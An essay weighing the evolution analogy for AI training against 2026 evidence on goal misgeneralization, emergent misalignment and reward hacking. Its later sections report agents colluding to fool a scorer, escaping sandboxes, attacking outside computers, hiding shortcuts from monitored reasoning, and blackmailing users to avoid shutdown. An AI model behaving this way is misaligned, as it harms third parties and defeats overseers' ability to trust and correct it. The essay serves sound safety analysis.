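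The reviewer's objection works because speakers judge contraception by its effect on the number of children, but sucralose by its effect on calories. By the first standard, sucralose may do some good, and the craving for ordinary sugar is now the better example of a desire that has lost its old benefit. The objection doesn't affect the claim about prediction, because a calorie-free sweetener would have been just as hard to foresee whether it helped people or harmed them.

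Diet soda also shows one desire correcting another. People drink it partly because they want to be healthy as well as taste something sweet. An AI with several drives might restrain itself similarly, but only if at least one of those drives favored human welfare.

### What one case can show

Even if everyone agreed that human drives clearly diverge from what selection favored, humans would be only one example. Suppose that AI training belongs to the same reference class, and that before looking at any cases we treat every frequency of divergence from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, then estimates the chance of divergence in the next case as (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67 percent. The same assumptions gave 50 percent before we had looked at any cases, so the human example raises the estimate by only 17 points. The true frequency has a 95 percent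 chance of lying between about 16 and 99 percent.

Some human desires still serve their evolved function better than others. With contraception, the desire for sex produces fewer children than it once did, but parents' care still mostly helps their children survive, as it did for their ancestors. Pessimists about AI can therefore cite contraception, while optimists can cite parental care.

The human case refutes the claim that selecting for one thing must produce a mind that wants that thing. But it doesn't show how often a mind's wants differ from what was selected for, or how severe the mismatch is.

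## Whether training an AI resembles natural selection

The history of human drives is evidence about AI only if training an AI is enough like natural selection. Both are optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", as Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book. Critics accept this likeness but object that selection and training adjust different parts of a learner, and that this changes what we should expect from AI.

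### What changes, and how

In natural selection, parents pass on copies of their genes with occasional errors, and the genes of offspring that leave more descendants become more common. What an animal has learned does not enter its genes. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes a neural network's weights, which store nearly everything the network has learned.

The table compares these two processes with two others that critics think are closer to AI training.

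| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Learning within a lifetime | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | genes | genes | connections between brain cells | weights |
| What produces the change | random variation, then unequal reproduction | random variation, then the breeder's choice of parents | the brain's response to errors and rewards | a calculation for every weight |
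| Who chooses the situations | nobody | the breeder | partly parents, teachers and the learner | the developers |
| Who decides what counts as success | nobody | the breeder | mostly inherited reward circuits | the developers |

The processes also differ in how much information each step provides. If half the animals in a generation leave offspring, whether a particular animal does so gives at most one bit of information about its genes. A 1,000-token page of text gives a language model far more. Barak puts the larger GPT-3's error at 1.73 per token, or about 2.5 bits, so the page contains roughly 2,500 bits that the model failed to predict. Gradient descent uses them to correct all the weights at once.

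Yudkowsky knows about this difference but draws another conclusion from it. He has estimated that humans carry only 7.5 megabytes of data learned by evolution, about 1 percent of what the genome could hold. On Bankless he called this an information bottleneck and said it pushed selection towards simpler solutions, so gradient descent would do "a weirder thing". If he is right, the difference makes AI less predictable than humans were.

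### Two training runs

Quintin Pope, whose work Barnett cited against the evolution analogy, thinks we learn "roughly nothing" from the analogy about how hard it is to give an AI good goals. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) divides every learner into three levels. The top level is a mostly fixed recipe for learning, which is the genome in humans and the training code in AI. The middle level is what the learner has picked up, stored in the connections between brain cells or in the weights. The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies what is stored to the current situation.

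Pope argues that natural selection acts on genes, while the brain learns its contents from experience. He allows for exceptions, such as the circuits that regulate the heartbeat, and he doesn't claim that people are born blank slates. Genes influence what people come to value by shaping what feels rewarding, but he thinks people learn the values themselves.

He concludes that ancient and modern humans are products of two separate training runs, because modern people start with fresh brains and learn in the modern world rather than bringing brains trained on the savannah into it. Engineers who worry about an AI's behaviour after release, however, are asking what one trained system will do in a new setting. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more than one system tested on both, so someone who treats the ancestral world as humanity's training will overestimate how much an AI's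 behaviour will change after release.

Pope explains the taste for ice cream in the same way. Ancestors who ate sugary and fatty food had more children, so people inherited reward circuits that respond to sugar and fat. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits respond, and the person learns to want it again because it was rewarding. Companies profit by making foods that trigger the circuits strongly. The lesson for developers, he writes, is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", though he admits that this may be hard when they don't know exactly what their training rewards.

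His remaining objection is that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favor circuits that made people care about it. He compares this to trying to steer a plane to a particular airport by choosing only the shape of its body before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. An AI trained on human writing, by contrast, will presumably have a concept of human values while developers are still training it.

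This difference could make the analogy fail, because it removes one reason humans ended up not caring about fitness. It doesn't show that an AI will care about human values, since a system can understand a concept without acting on it. But developers can reward behaviour that fits the concept, whereas natural selection had no such behaviour to reward.

The ice cream explanation is less reassuring because it only accounts for people liking ice cream once it exists. People also invented ice cream, and they invented contraception to keep a reward while avoiding its usual result. As Harms argued, developers may be unable to prepare an AI for such inventions.

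Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, applies similar reasoning to Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly advance and its good behaviour won't keep up. The animals of one generation go through many billions of learning steps between them, but all of that learning is lost when they die, and selection then slightly changes the balance of traits. Humans advanced quickly once they could pass on much of what they had learned. Gradient descent keeps what was learned from one step to the next, so AI training doesn't have that loss to overcome.

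*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope goes too far in dismissing evolution even as an illustration. If we ignored every past case that we understood and that did not directly apply to AI, we would have to throw out most arguments from comparable cases. This is a fair reply to the claim that evolution tells us nothing. But knowing the mechanism behind a case should still change how much weight we give it, as it did with the Moon, where the lack of air mattered more than the round shape.

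### Training a procedure that trains a network

Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025 in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay written with Erdil and Besiroglu, the two other founders of his company, Mechanize. They agree that evolution and gradient descent both make repeated adjustments according to some measure of success, but say that "the similarities basically stop there." The genome holds very little information compared with the brain and none of what an organism learns in its lifetime, so selection has only coarse control over motives.

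They compare selection to training a procedure that then trains a network. The network could easily develop quirks that nobody could predict from the goal used to choose the procedure. That would be little evidence of how well people can predict a network they train directly, when they know both the goal and the data. A question on the forum LessWrong, *natural selection vs gradient descent*, makes a similar distinction. Selection works on the brain's layout, its starting state and its rules for learning, while gradient descent is itself a rule for learning.

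Barnett and colleagues therefore think that gradient descent is closer to learning within a lifetime. For example, they say we can confidently predict that a child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will come to think so too. "You do get what you train for," they write, reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter.

The example shows that upbringing can instil a specific moral belief that no gene encodes. But medieval merchants under a ban on interest often disguised it as a fee or a currency exchange, so teaching people a rule did not ensure that they kept to its purpose. The child also inherits a brain that readily picks up the values of people nearby. A reader of Pope's essay mentioned Yudkowsky's old reply that kindness works on children partly because of how they are built, and might not work on an AI.

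### One goal, learned in two ways

To see where the surprises come from, suppose an engineer wants a creature to eat whatever gives it the most energy. Its world has three foods, and a fourth will appear later.

| Food | Sweetness | Wobble | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ripe fruit | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| unripe fruit | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| leaves | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| diet jelly (arrives later) | 10 | 1 | 0 |

In one version, the engineer can adjust only the creature's reward circuits, and sees only how much energy it has gathered by the end of its life. Creatures that find sweetness rewarding learn to eat ripe fruit and do well, so the engineer keeps their circuits. When the jelly arrives, new creatures taste it, get a reward of 10 instead of the 8 that fruit gives, and learn to eat nothing else. They starve, although each has learned exactly what its circuits rewarded.

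In the other version, the engineer trains the behaviour directly. The creature predicts the energy in each food as

prediction = *w* × sweetness + *v* × wobble

and eats the food with the highest prediction. Gradient descent on the first three foods sets *w* to 10, which fits them perfectly. It never changes *v*, because none of those foods wobbles and so *v* has no effect on the error. If *v* started at zero, the creature predicts 100 for the jelly and starves as well.

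The two methods differ in how easily the engineer can fix the problem. Adding the jelly to the training examples makes the error depend on *v*, and gradient descent moves *v* towards −100, where the predictions for all four foods are right. An engineer who could adjust only the reward circuits would have to try variations, wait for the creatures to live out their lives, and hope that one variation made them dislike wobbling food. Direct training is therefore much better at correcting a problem someone has noticed, but it doesn't prevent mistakes about things nobody included in the examples.

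### What counts as an AI's lifetime

Yudkowsky did not respond in detail to Pope's objections about evolution. He called Pope's essay "kinda long", asked which part was strongest, and said Pope should have addressed his written arguments instead of an unscripted podcast for a general audience. Pope replied that he had done so seven months earlier, in a post about Yudkowsky's claim that training on an exact measure of error does not produce a mind that pursues that measure.

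One of Yudkowsky's corrections revealed that he and Pope disagreed about what to compare a human lifetime to, and this disagreement underlay the rest. Yudkowsky had said on the podcast that AI systems, unlike people, don't get smarter as you run them. Pope took this to mean that they don't improve during training, which is false. Yudkowsky explained that he meant GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone uses it. This surprised Pope, who was comparing a human lifetime to the whole of an AI's training, while Yudkowsky was comparing it to a single use of the finished system.

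Others have deliberately made Yudkowsky's comparison. In Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the long training run corresponds to evolution, and learning is what happens when a finished model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A reader of Pope's essay proposed the same comparison, likening training to many past lifetimes and the current prompt to the present one.

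Language models do learn from their prompts, so the comparison has some basis, but weights are a poor match for genes. A newborn child knows no history or chemistry, while a newly trained language model knows a great deal of both before anyone prompts it, and developers have already adjusted how it treats people. Pope's version better describes what a model learns in training. Buckman's becomes more useful when a model works alone for a long time and has to learn as it goes.

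Reinforcement learning strengthens the comparison with evolution. An AI system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For chatbots, the score often comes from a second neural network trained on people's ratings. Defenders of the analogy point out that this network plays the role of the inherited reward circuits. Developers choose how the system earns its rewards without choosing each reward, much as in the first version of the jelly example. However, they can inspect the scores and retrain the second network within days.

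Newer systems write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and training may reward only the answer. One reader asked whether this made AI training more like evolution, since a lot of thinking now takes place between rewards. Another replied that training can still act on the content of the reasoning, whereas natural selection can't pass an animal's experiences on through its genes. The AI also keeps what it has learned from one problem to the next, while each new animal has to start again.

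### When selection becomes gradient descent

Under some conditions, random mutation and selection do the same thing on average as gradient descent. Take a single weight *x*, with an error *U*(*x*), and change it by a small random amount of typical size σ. If the error falls, keep the change. If it rises by Δ*U*, keep the change with probability *e*^(−βΔ*U*), where a larger β means stricter selection. Helpful changes always survive and harmful ones only sometimes, so the weight drifts downhill. For small changes, the average movement per round is

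−(βσ²/2) × d*U*/d*x*

which is the gradient descent rule with a step size of βσ²/2.

With β = 1, σ = 0.1 and a slope of 2, the weight moves downhill by an average of 0.01 per round, but each mutation typically moves it by 0.1 in either direction. The downhill drift takes about 100 rounds to become as large as the accumulated random movement. Gradient descent makes the same progress without the random movement because it calculates the slope instead of finding it by trial. Buckman likewise calls gradient descent a vastly more efficient way to work out the same update.

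Oliver Sourbut has derived a result of this kind for simplified versions of natural selection. His argument assumes the following:

- Each set of genes has a fixed fitness score, which changes smoothly as the genes change.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers whose length never changes.
- Mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction.
- The population does not split into separate species.

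Real genes come in discrete units, and an animal's fitness depends on its rivals and surroundings. Sourbut acknowledges these gaps, along with others such as culture, mate choice and conflict between genes in the same body. He still thinks the result makes natural selection a useful starting point when we lack more specific evidence about AI.

One critic objected to calling this an equivalence because randomness takes a different form in natural selection than in AI training, and the size of each step depends on the slope in a different way. The critic also expected a real population to spread out and divide, like dye in water, and thought the two processes had little in common beyond searching locally and involving chance. Sourbut answered that engineers use many variants of gradient descent with different step sizes. He tentatively guessed that the choice between them doesn't affect the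 conclusions people want to draw about AI.

Sourbut is probably right that step sizes matter little here, but another critic raised a more serious problem. Assuming a fixed score for each set of genes leaves out everything that happens between genes and behaviour, including all of an animal's learning. The proof also doesn't answer Pope's objection, because it concerns how the search moves and he is objecting to what is being searched. Even if selection follows a gradient, it changes genes, which are instructions for building a learner. Sourbut accepts that genomes are more like settings or reward systems than complete minds.

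Debaters also disagree about whether the analogy predicts anything apart from doom. One defender said that species become too specialised for one habitat, just as models become too specialised for their training data, and that antibiotic-resistant bacteria tend to do worse when there are no antibiotics, just as models hardened against attack tend to do worse in general. A critic replied that people had found these parallels after the fact, whereas brains had helped engineers design AI systems, including networks for recognising images. That counts in favor of comparing AI training with learning in brains, though engineers could borrow a design from the brain without learning from it what goals a system will have.

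### Breeding an AI

In January 2026 a blogger proposed selective breeding as a closer match than natural selection, because breeders decide what situations their animals face and which behaviour to reward. One example is the golden retriever, discussed earlier as an alternative to Cotra's chimpanzee. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong response of the bonding hormone oxytocin. Breeders produced these traits without giving dogs any concept of what people want from a companion.

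If the comparison holds, AI systems should learn behaviour suited to the situations they trained in, rather than pursue high scores everywhere. Most failures should come from rewarding the wrong thing. For example, dogs bred for aggression are responsible for most unprovoked attacks, and chatbots trained to please users sometimes encourage delusions.

The blogger expects gradient descent to do better than breeding because it adjusts every weight on every example, while breeders must wait for a useful variation to appear. Gradient descent can also give a system detailed concepts of human welfare, which breeding could hardly encode in a genome. Breeding is still a closer analogy than human learning in one respect, because breeders and developers can choose what to reward, while parents can't redesign the reward circuits that sometimes make cruelty or cheating feel good to a child.

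This fairly hopeful comparison also has an unsettling version. The blogger imagines superintelligent dogs that love having owners and replace humanity with better owners, who play with them more. The dogs would still have the affection that people bred into them. The trouble would come from their acting on it with far more power than any dog has had.

### Both sides of "The Standard Analogy"

*The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024) presents the dispute as a conversation between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. When Doomimir offers human evolution as empirical evidence, Simplicia complains that she was hoping for evidence about AI. He replies that evolution is the only known case of an outer search process producing a general intelligence, and that developers are using another such process without understanding what it builds.

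Simplicia answers that training often gives people exactly what they trained for. Researchers trained a network to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, then examined it and found that it had learned a method for doing this. She adds that nobody could breed an animal to speak perfect English. Doomimir accepts the arithmetic result but thinks it depends on the task and the method of search, so it can't show that training for good values will produce them.

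He also gives examples of breeding gone wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small group size, they got insects that ate larvae instead of breeding less. When they selected the chickens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got bullies that made their neighbours less productive. Simplicia accepts both examples but blames the experimenters for not thinking carefully about what they were selecting for. The chicken example supports her, because a hen can become the top layer in her coop either by laying more eggs or by stopping others from laying, and an experimenter could have foreseen this.

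Her best argument is that AI training provides more frequent feedback than evolution did. Evolution selected for genes that spread, however the animal spread them, so it produced whatever drives were easiest to find. Developers can supply billions of examples of the behavior they want, which leaves much less room for strange drives. She also notes that reinforcement learning for chatbots often includes a penalty for moving too far from what the model learned from human text. This discourages bizarre ways of earning a reward, because a response that the original model would almost never give incurs a very large penalty.

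Doomimir answers that such a system is bound to look good, because developers trained it to look good to them, and that early humans would also have seemed to be doing well at spreading their genes. Simplicia thinks alien observers could still have predicted that civilised people would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir agrees that sensible aliens could have, but says they would also predict that chatbots would have strange goals that humans have no words for.

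The conversation ends with Doomimir and Simplicia disagreeing about how exact an AI's goals need to be. Doomimir supposes that a good future requires getting 100 bits of those goals right, which would give a random guess about one chance in 10³⁰. If so, making a system somewhat more humanlike gains only a few of the bits needed. Simplicia suspects that an approximation could preserve much of what people value. We can't settle this by looking at evolution or dog breeding. Doomimir's 100 bits are an assumption, and developers don't guess at random.

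### Which conclusions survive

If natural selection is the right comparison, a process can select hard for one result and still produce a mind that doesn't want it. Pope's objections don't refute this, but they give good reasons to doubt that it will happen as readily when developers can correct behaviour directly. They do refute the stronger claim that training bears no predictable relation to an AI's goals.

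Selective breeding gives more reason to think that developers can produce traits they can see and measure. It also shows the danger of measuring carelessly, as with the chickens. But it offers no evidence about an AI that behaves well only while somebody is checking, the danger raised earlier in discussing the golden retriever.

Optimists most often prefer to compare AI training to learning within a lifetime, but that comparison doesn't have to lead to optimism. One participant rejected the evolution analogy but reached a similar conclusion from human learning alone. They imagined a demigod called Ev, who designs human brains herself 100,000 years ago. She wants people to have many descendants, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn, a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design on the savannah, then leaves people to themselves.

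Ev would be surprised by much of what followed. People came to care about tattoos and horoscopes. They took drugs to weaken the hunger she had given them, and satisfied their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Her design rewarded sensible things in the world where she tested it, but people then changed that world and, to some extent, themselves.

This version avoids Pope's objection about indirect control, because Ev chose the rewards deliberately. It depends on AI systems inventing new technology and acting for long periods without detailed human approval, which its author expects some of them to do. Ev left people alone for 100,000 years, but developers could step in much sooner if they noticed the change while the AI would still let them correct it.

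## Whether trained AI systems pursue goals nobody intended

Researchers can test the evolution argument's main claim on AI systems instead of arguing from people's taste for ice cream. They train a system, change something about its surroundings and record what it does next. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also had to explain why some of their agents (AI systems that take many steps to complete a task) had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

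### The coin and the bad guide

The early experiments looked for goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

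During training, "go right" had worked as well as "get the coin", much as a taste for sugar once worked as well as a taste for energy. Langosco and colleagues make the comparison with human evolution themselves. But they also found that agents got much better at finding moved coins when just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and that more variety helped further.

An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its score has to be compared with a baseline. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The standard agent could have scored slightly higher because it was better at dodging. Another agent, trained on the same levels with a different method, learned to turn back for coins that the standard agent missed, even though it received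 no rewards in the new levels. The training levels alone therefore did not make it inevitable that the standard agent would learn the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training had never required it to choose between color and shape. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were worthless.

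To distinguish a wrong goal from a malfunction, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One probability, *p*_agt(τ), is for something pursuing a reward of some kind to take that path. The other, *p*_dev(τ), is for a mechanism that follows a fixed routine. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

*p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ)

Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a system misgeneralizes its goal when it can still do what its makers intended but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The definition doesn't require the system to have any "desire". In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training a partner always showed it the way. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, although it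 could observe the penalties it was collecting. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which hurt its score far less.

A language model made a similar mistake without any further training. Shah and colleagues showed it ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknown quantities that it had to ask the user about. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

These experiments show that the problem can happen, but not how often it will. The researchers deliberately built ambiguity into most of the training, and when they removed it, the systems usually improved. They could remove it because they knew which two goals the training had failed to distinguish. Developers of a general-purpose AI would have to find such ambiguities among billions of examples.

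### Misbehaviour that spreads

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger result, first reported in February 2025 and published in expanded form in *Nature* the following January. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

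Control models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learned the intent implied by the answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, reports the same effect after training on incorrect advice in several fields. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the network, which they linked to a "toxic persona", that grew stronger during this training and then appeared when the model answered unrelated questions.

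Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment and say that it surprised even researchers in the field. That supports the pessimists' claim that training has effects nobody foresees. It gives much weaker support to the claim that good training produces bad goals, because the model was trained on bad behaviour and produced more of it. Good behaviour may also spread, since further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced the misbehaviour, even when the examples came from a different subject.

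The effect is also less random than it first looked. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict a model's score on a question from the model's internal activity before the extra training. If that holds up, developers might identify some weak points in advance.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies for misalignment can leave a model that seems aligned until a prompt resembles the training that caused the problem. GPT-4o gave its most misaligned answers when ordinary questions were wrapped in a programming template, so a developer who asked only the plain questions would have underestimated the problem.

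### Training that rewards cheating

In those experiments, people chose the bad examples. Developers can also reward bad behaviour by accident. In much of today's training, a program or another model scores a system's work on tasks, and the system sometimes finds a way to get the score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on its programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated settings. Golechha, Black and Bloom have since studied the effect outside a company's own training system in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

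Anthropic researchers later tried this on a larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of real training tasks that they knew were open to cheating. They wanted to see what might have happened if the company had not worked hard to find and fix such flaws. The model, named Hacker-Opus, cheated in training. In simulated tests, it also escaped from its test environment, attacked other systems to steal an answer key, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the same tests.

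Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved where there was no obvious grader or where misbehaving would not have raised its score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond its current task. They also found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong.

Both sides can use this experiment. The researchers rewarded cheating and the model learned to cheat, as Pope's explanation of ice cream would lead us to expect. But the model went from cheating on ordinary tasks to attacking outside computers, a much larger jump than from one sweet food to another. Pope's advice not to reward bad actions is sound, but Qi and colleagues say the industry has no general way to follow it, and they expect cheating to become harder to prevent as models improve.

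Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to look for trouble. Penalising signs of cheating in this reasoning can lead a model to leave them out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

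Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model discussed openly would have reported a big improvement. The training penalised one way of writing, which could produce this result without the model planning to deceive anyone. But the result still gives pessimists a measured example of training that improves how a model appears more than how it behaves. Google now cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

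### Agents that attacked real computers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety group. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, had earlier compared AI systems to home-raised chimpanzees and called for empirical tests.

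OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as written because the test was flawed. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they tried to fool it.

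OpenAI had not built that check into the scoring. The agents could have passed with the answers they already had, but they spent days preparing for a check that existed only in their reasoning. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, wrote in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

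The evidence about motives comes mostly from what the agents wrote in their reasoning. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of them. Their assignment covered about a week of activity and left out earlier incidents in training. They also could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, so they could not check how it would have acted in slightly different circumstances.

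In four incidents, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It identified two faults, which it called recklessness (continuing to pursue the task even when this could do harm) and biased reasoning (tending to explain away signs that the targets were real).

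The company examined the worst case more closely, which involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

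Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It also admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other problems in simulated office work, where leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. In similar tests a year earlier, models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

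### Better results from models that suspect a test

More recent models have done better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic published in November. The company put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. If the pessimists' theory implied that developers could not reduce this kind of behaviour, the test would count strongly against it.

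But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in a separate British government test, an early version considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases. At that rate, only 40 of 1,000 scenarios would be free of suspicion. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could still be as high as 7 percent. A model may also suspect a test without saying so.

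A model that suspects it is being tested might behave just as well outside a test, but its suspicion makes this harder to find out. Anthropic's incidents also included cases in which models wrote that they were in a simulation and attacked targets that were real. Believing that nothing is real can therefore make a model behave worse as well as better.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or the models' training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, a good safety record so far is weak evidence that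 more capable models will be safe.

### The coworker's cookies

Before any of these incidents, Barnett and his two co-founders at Mechanize had complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory was "functionally unfalsifiable". They wanted a theory that predicted something about existing AI systems, and were not asking Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. Millions of people, they wrote, used AI every day in situations that its training had never covered, and rarely if ever caught it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares still maintained that their theory fitted the evidence.

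Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives because developers trained it "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing". They add that many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely in some situations. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Sharing food is compatible with many goals, from generosity to a plan to poison everyone, but Barnett and colleagues say nobody should take the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

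We trust the cookies mainly because we already know that hardly any coworkers poison people. The cookies themselves are little evidence that a coworker is harmless, since a poisoner would bring them too. We have no similar record for superintelligences. The example works against someone whose only reason for suspicion is that a plot is possible. But Yudkowsky and Soares give other reasons, and the dispute is over how good those are.

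Friendly behaviour is weak evidence of good motives if an AI with bad motives would behave almost as well. Suppose we start with a 50 percent estimate that an AI has good motives. A system with good motives gives a friendly answer 99 percent of the time, and one with bad motives, trained to please, does so 95 percent of the time. Seeing one friendly answer raises our estimate only to 51 percent. If a system with bad motives would fail a harder test half the time, passing that test would raise the estimate from 50 to 66 percent. A million friendly conversations are also weaker evidence than a million independent tests, because the same training shaped all of them.

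Yudkowsky and Soares are right that friendly conversation proves little about an AI's motives, but this answers only part of the complaint. They also need to name a result that would be strong evidence of good motives, and say in advance what they would conclude from it. Otherwise they can dismiss good behaviour as training to please and count bad behaviour as confirmation, so no result could count against their theory.

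A commenter below the essay argued that some dangers would not appear until systems became very capable, so demanding evidence of them now is unreasonable. That may be true of an attempt to take over the world, since a system with no chance of succeeding has little reason to try. The argument is less convincing for the steps that lead up to such an attempt. If training tends to produce lasting goals that conflict with human ones, we should see some sign of this in systems that are good at planning but not yet able to take over.

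The optimists' theory would become just as hard to refute if they treated every new incident as one more rare problem to fix. Barnett and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list as humanlike and rare, and they point out that developers have fixed many earlier problems. But how rare the behaviour is depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic found serious attacks in seven runs among hundreds of millions of transcripts. When researchers recreated the circumstances, Mythos 5 acted harmfully about 80 percent of the time, so the behaviour was rare largely because the circumstances were rare.

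One of the essay's forecasts has been fairly accurate. The essay named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks because such hacking had already happened, and Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the 2026 attacks. The essay also argued that developers could learn from such failures because AI systems would become powerful gradually. It compared these systems to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but could not easily conquer the world.

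One of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows why it matters whether a failure is recoverable. An agent earned rewards by cutting down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. As it became more skilful, it cut down nearly all of them, and its rewards collapsed. It eventually learned to harvest without destroying the forest. When the researchers changed the game so that a forest with no trees left could not regrow, the agent still cut them all down, and further learning could not bring them back. Barnett and colleagues think AI failures will be recoverable for long enough to learn from them, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important failure will be unrecoverable.

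### Lasting goals or bad habits

In a February 2026 paper, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic's researchers asked whether AI systems that fail are pursuing goals nobody intended or are a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The argument for doom depends on AI systems having goals, because a system without them can do a lot of damage but has no reason to overcome the people who try to correct it.

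Betley and colleagues describe the harm in their results as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", which is closer to a habit than a goal. A model that praises dictators in one answer and recommends dangerous pills in another isn't pursuing any particular goal. A programming template also brings out the behaviour, which looks more like a triggered habit than a goal.

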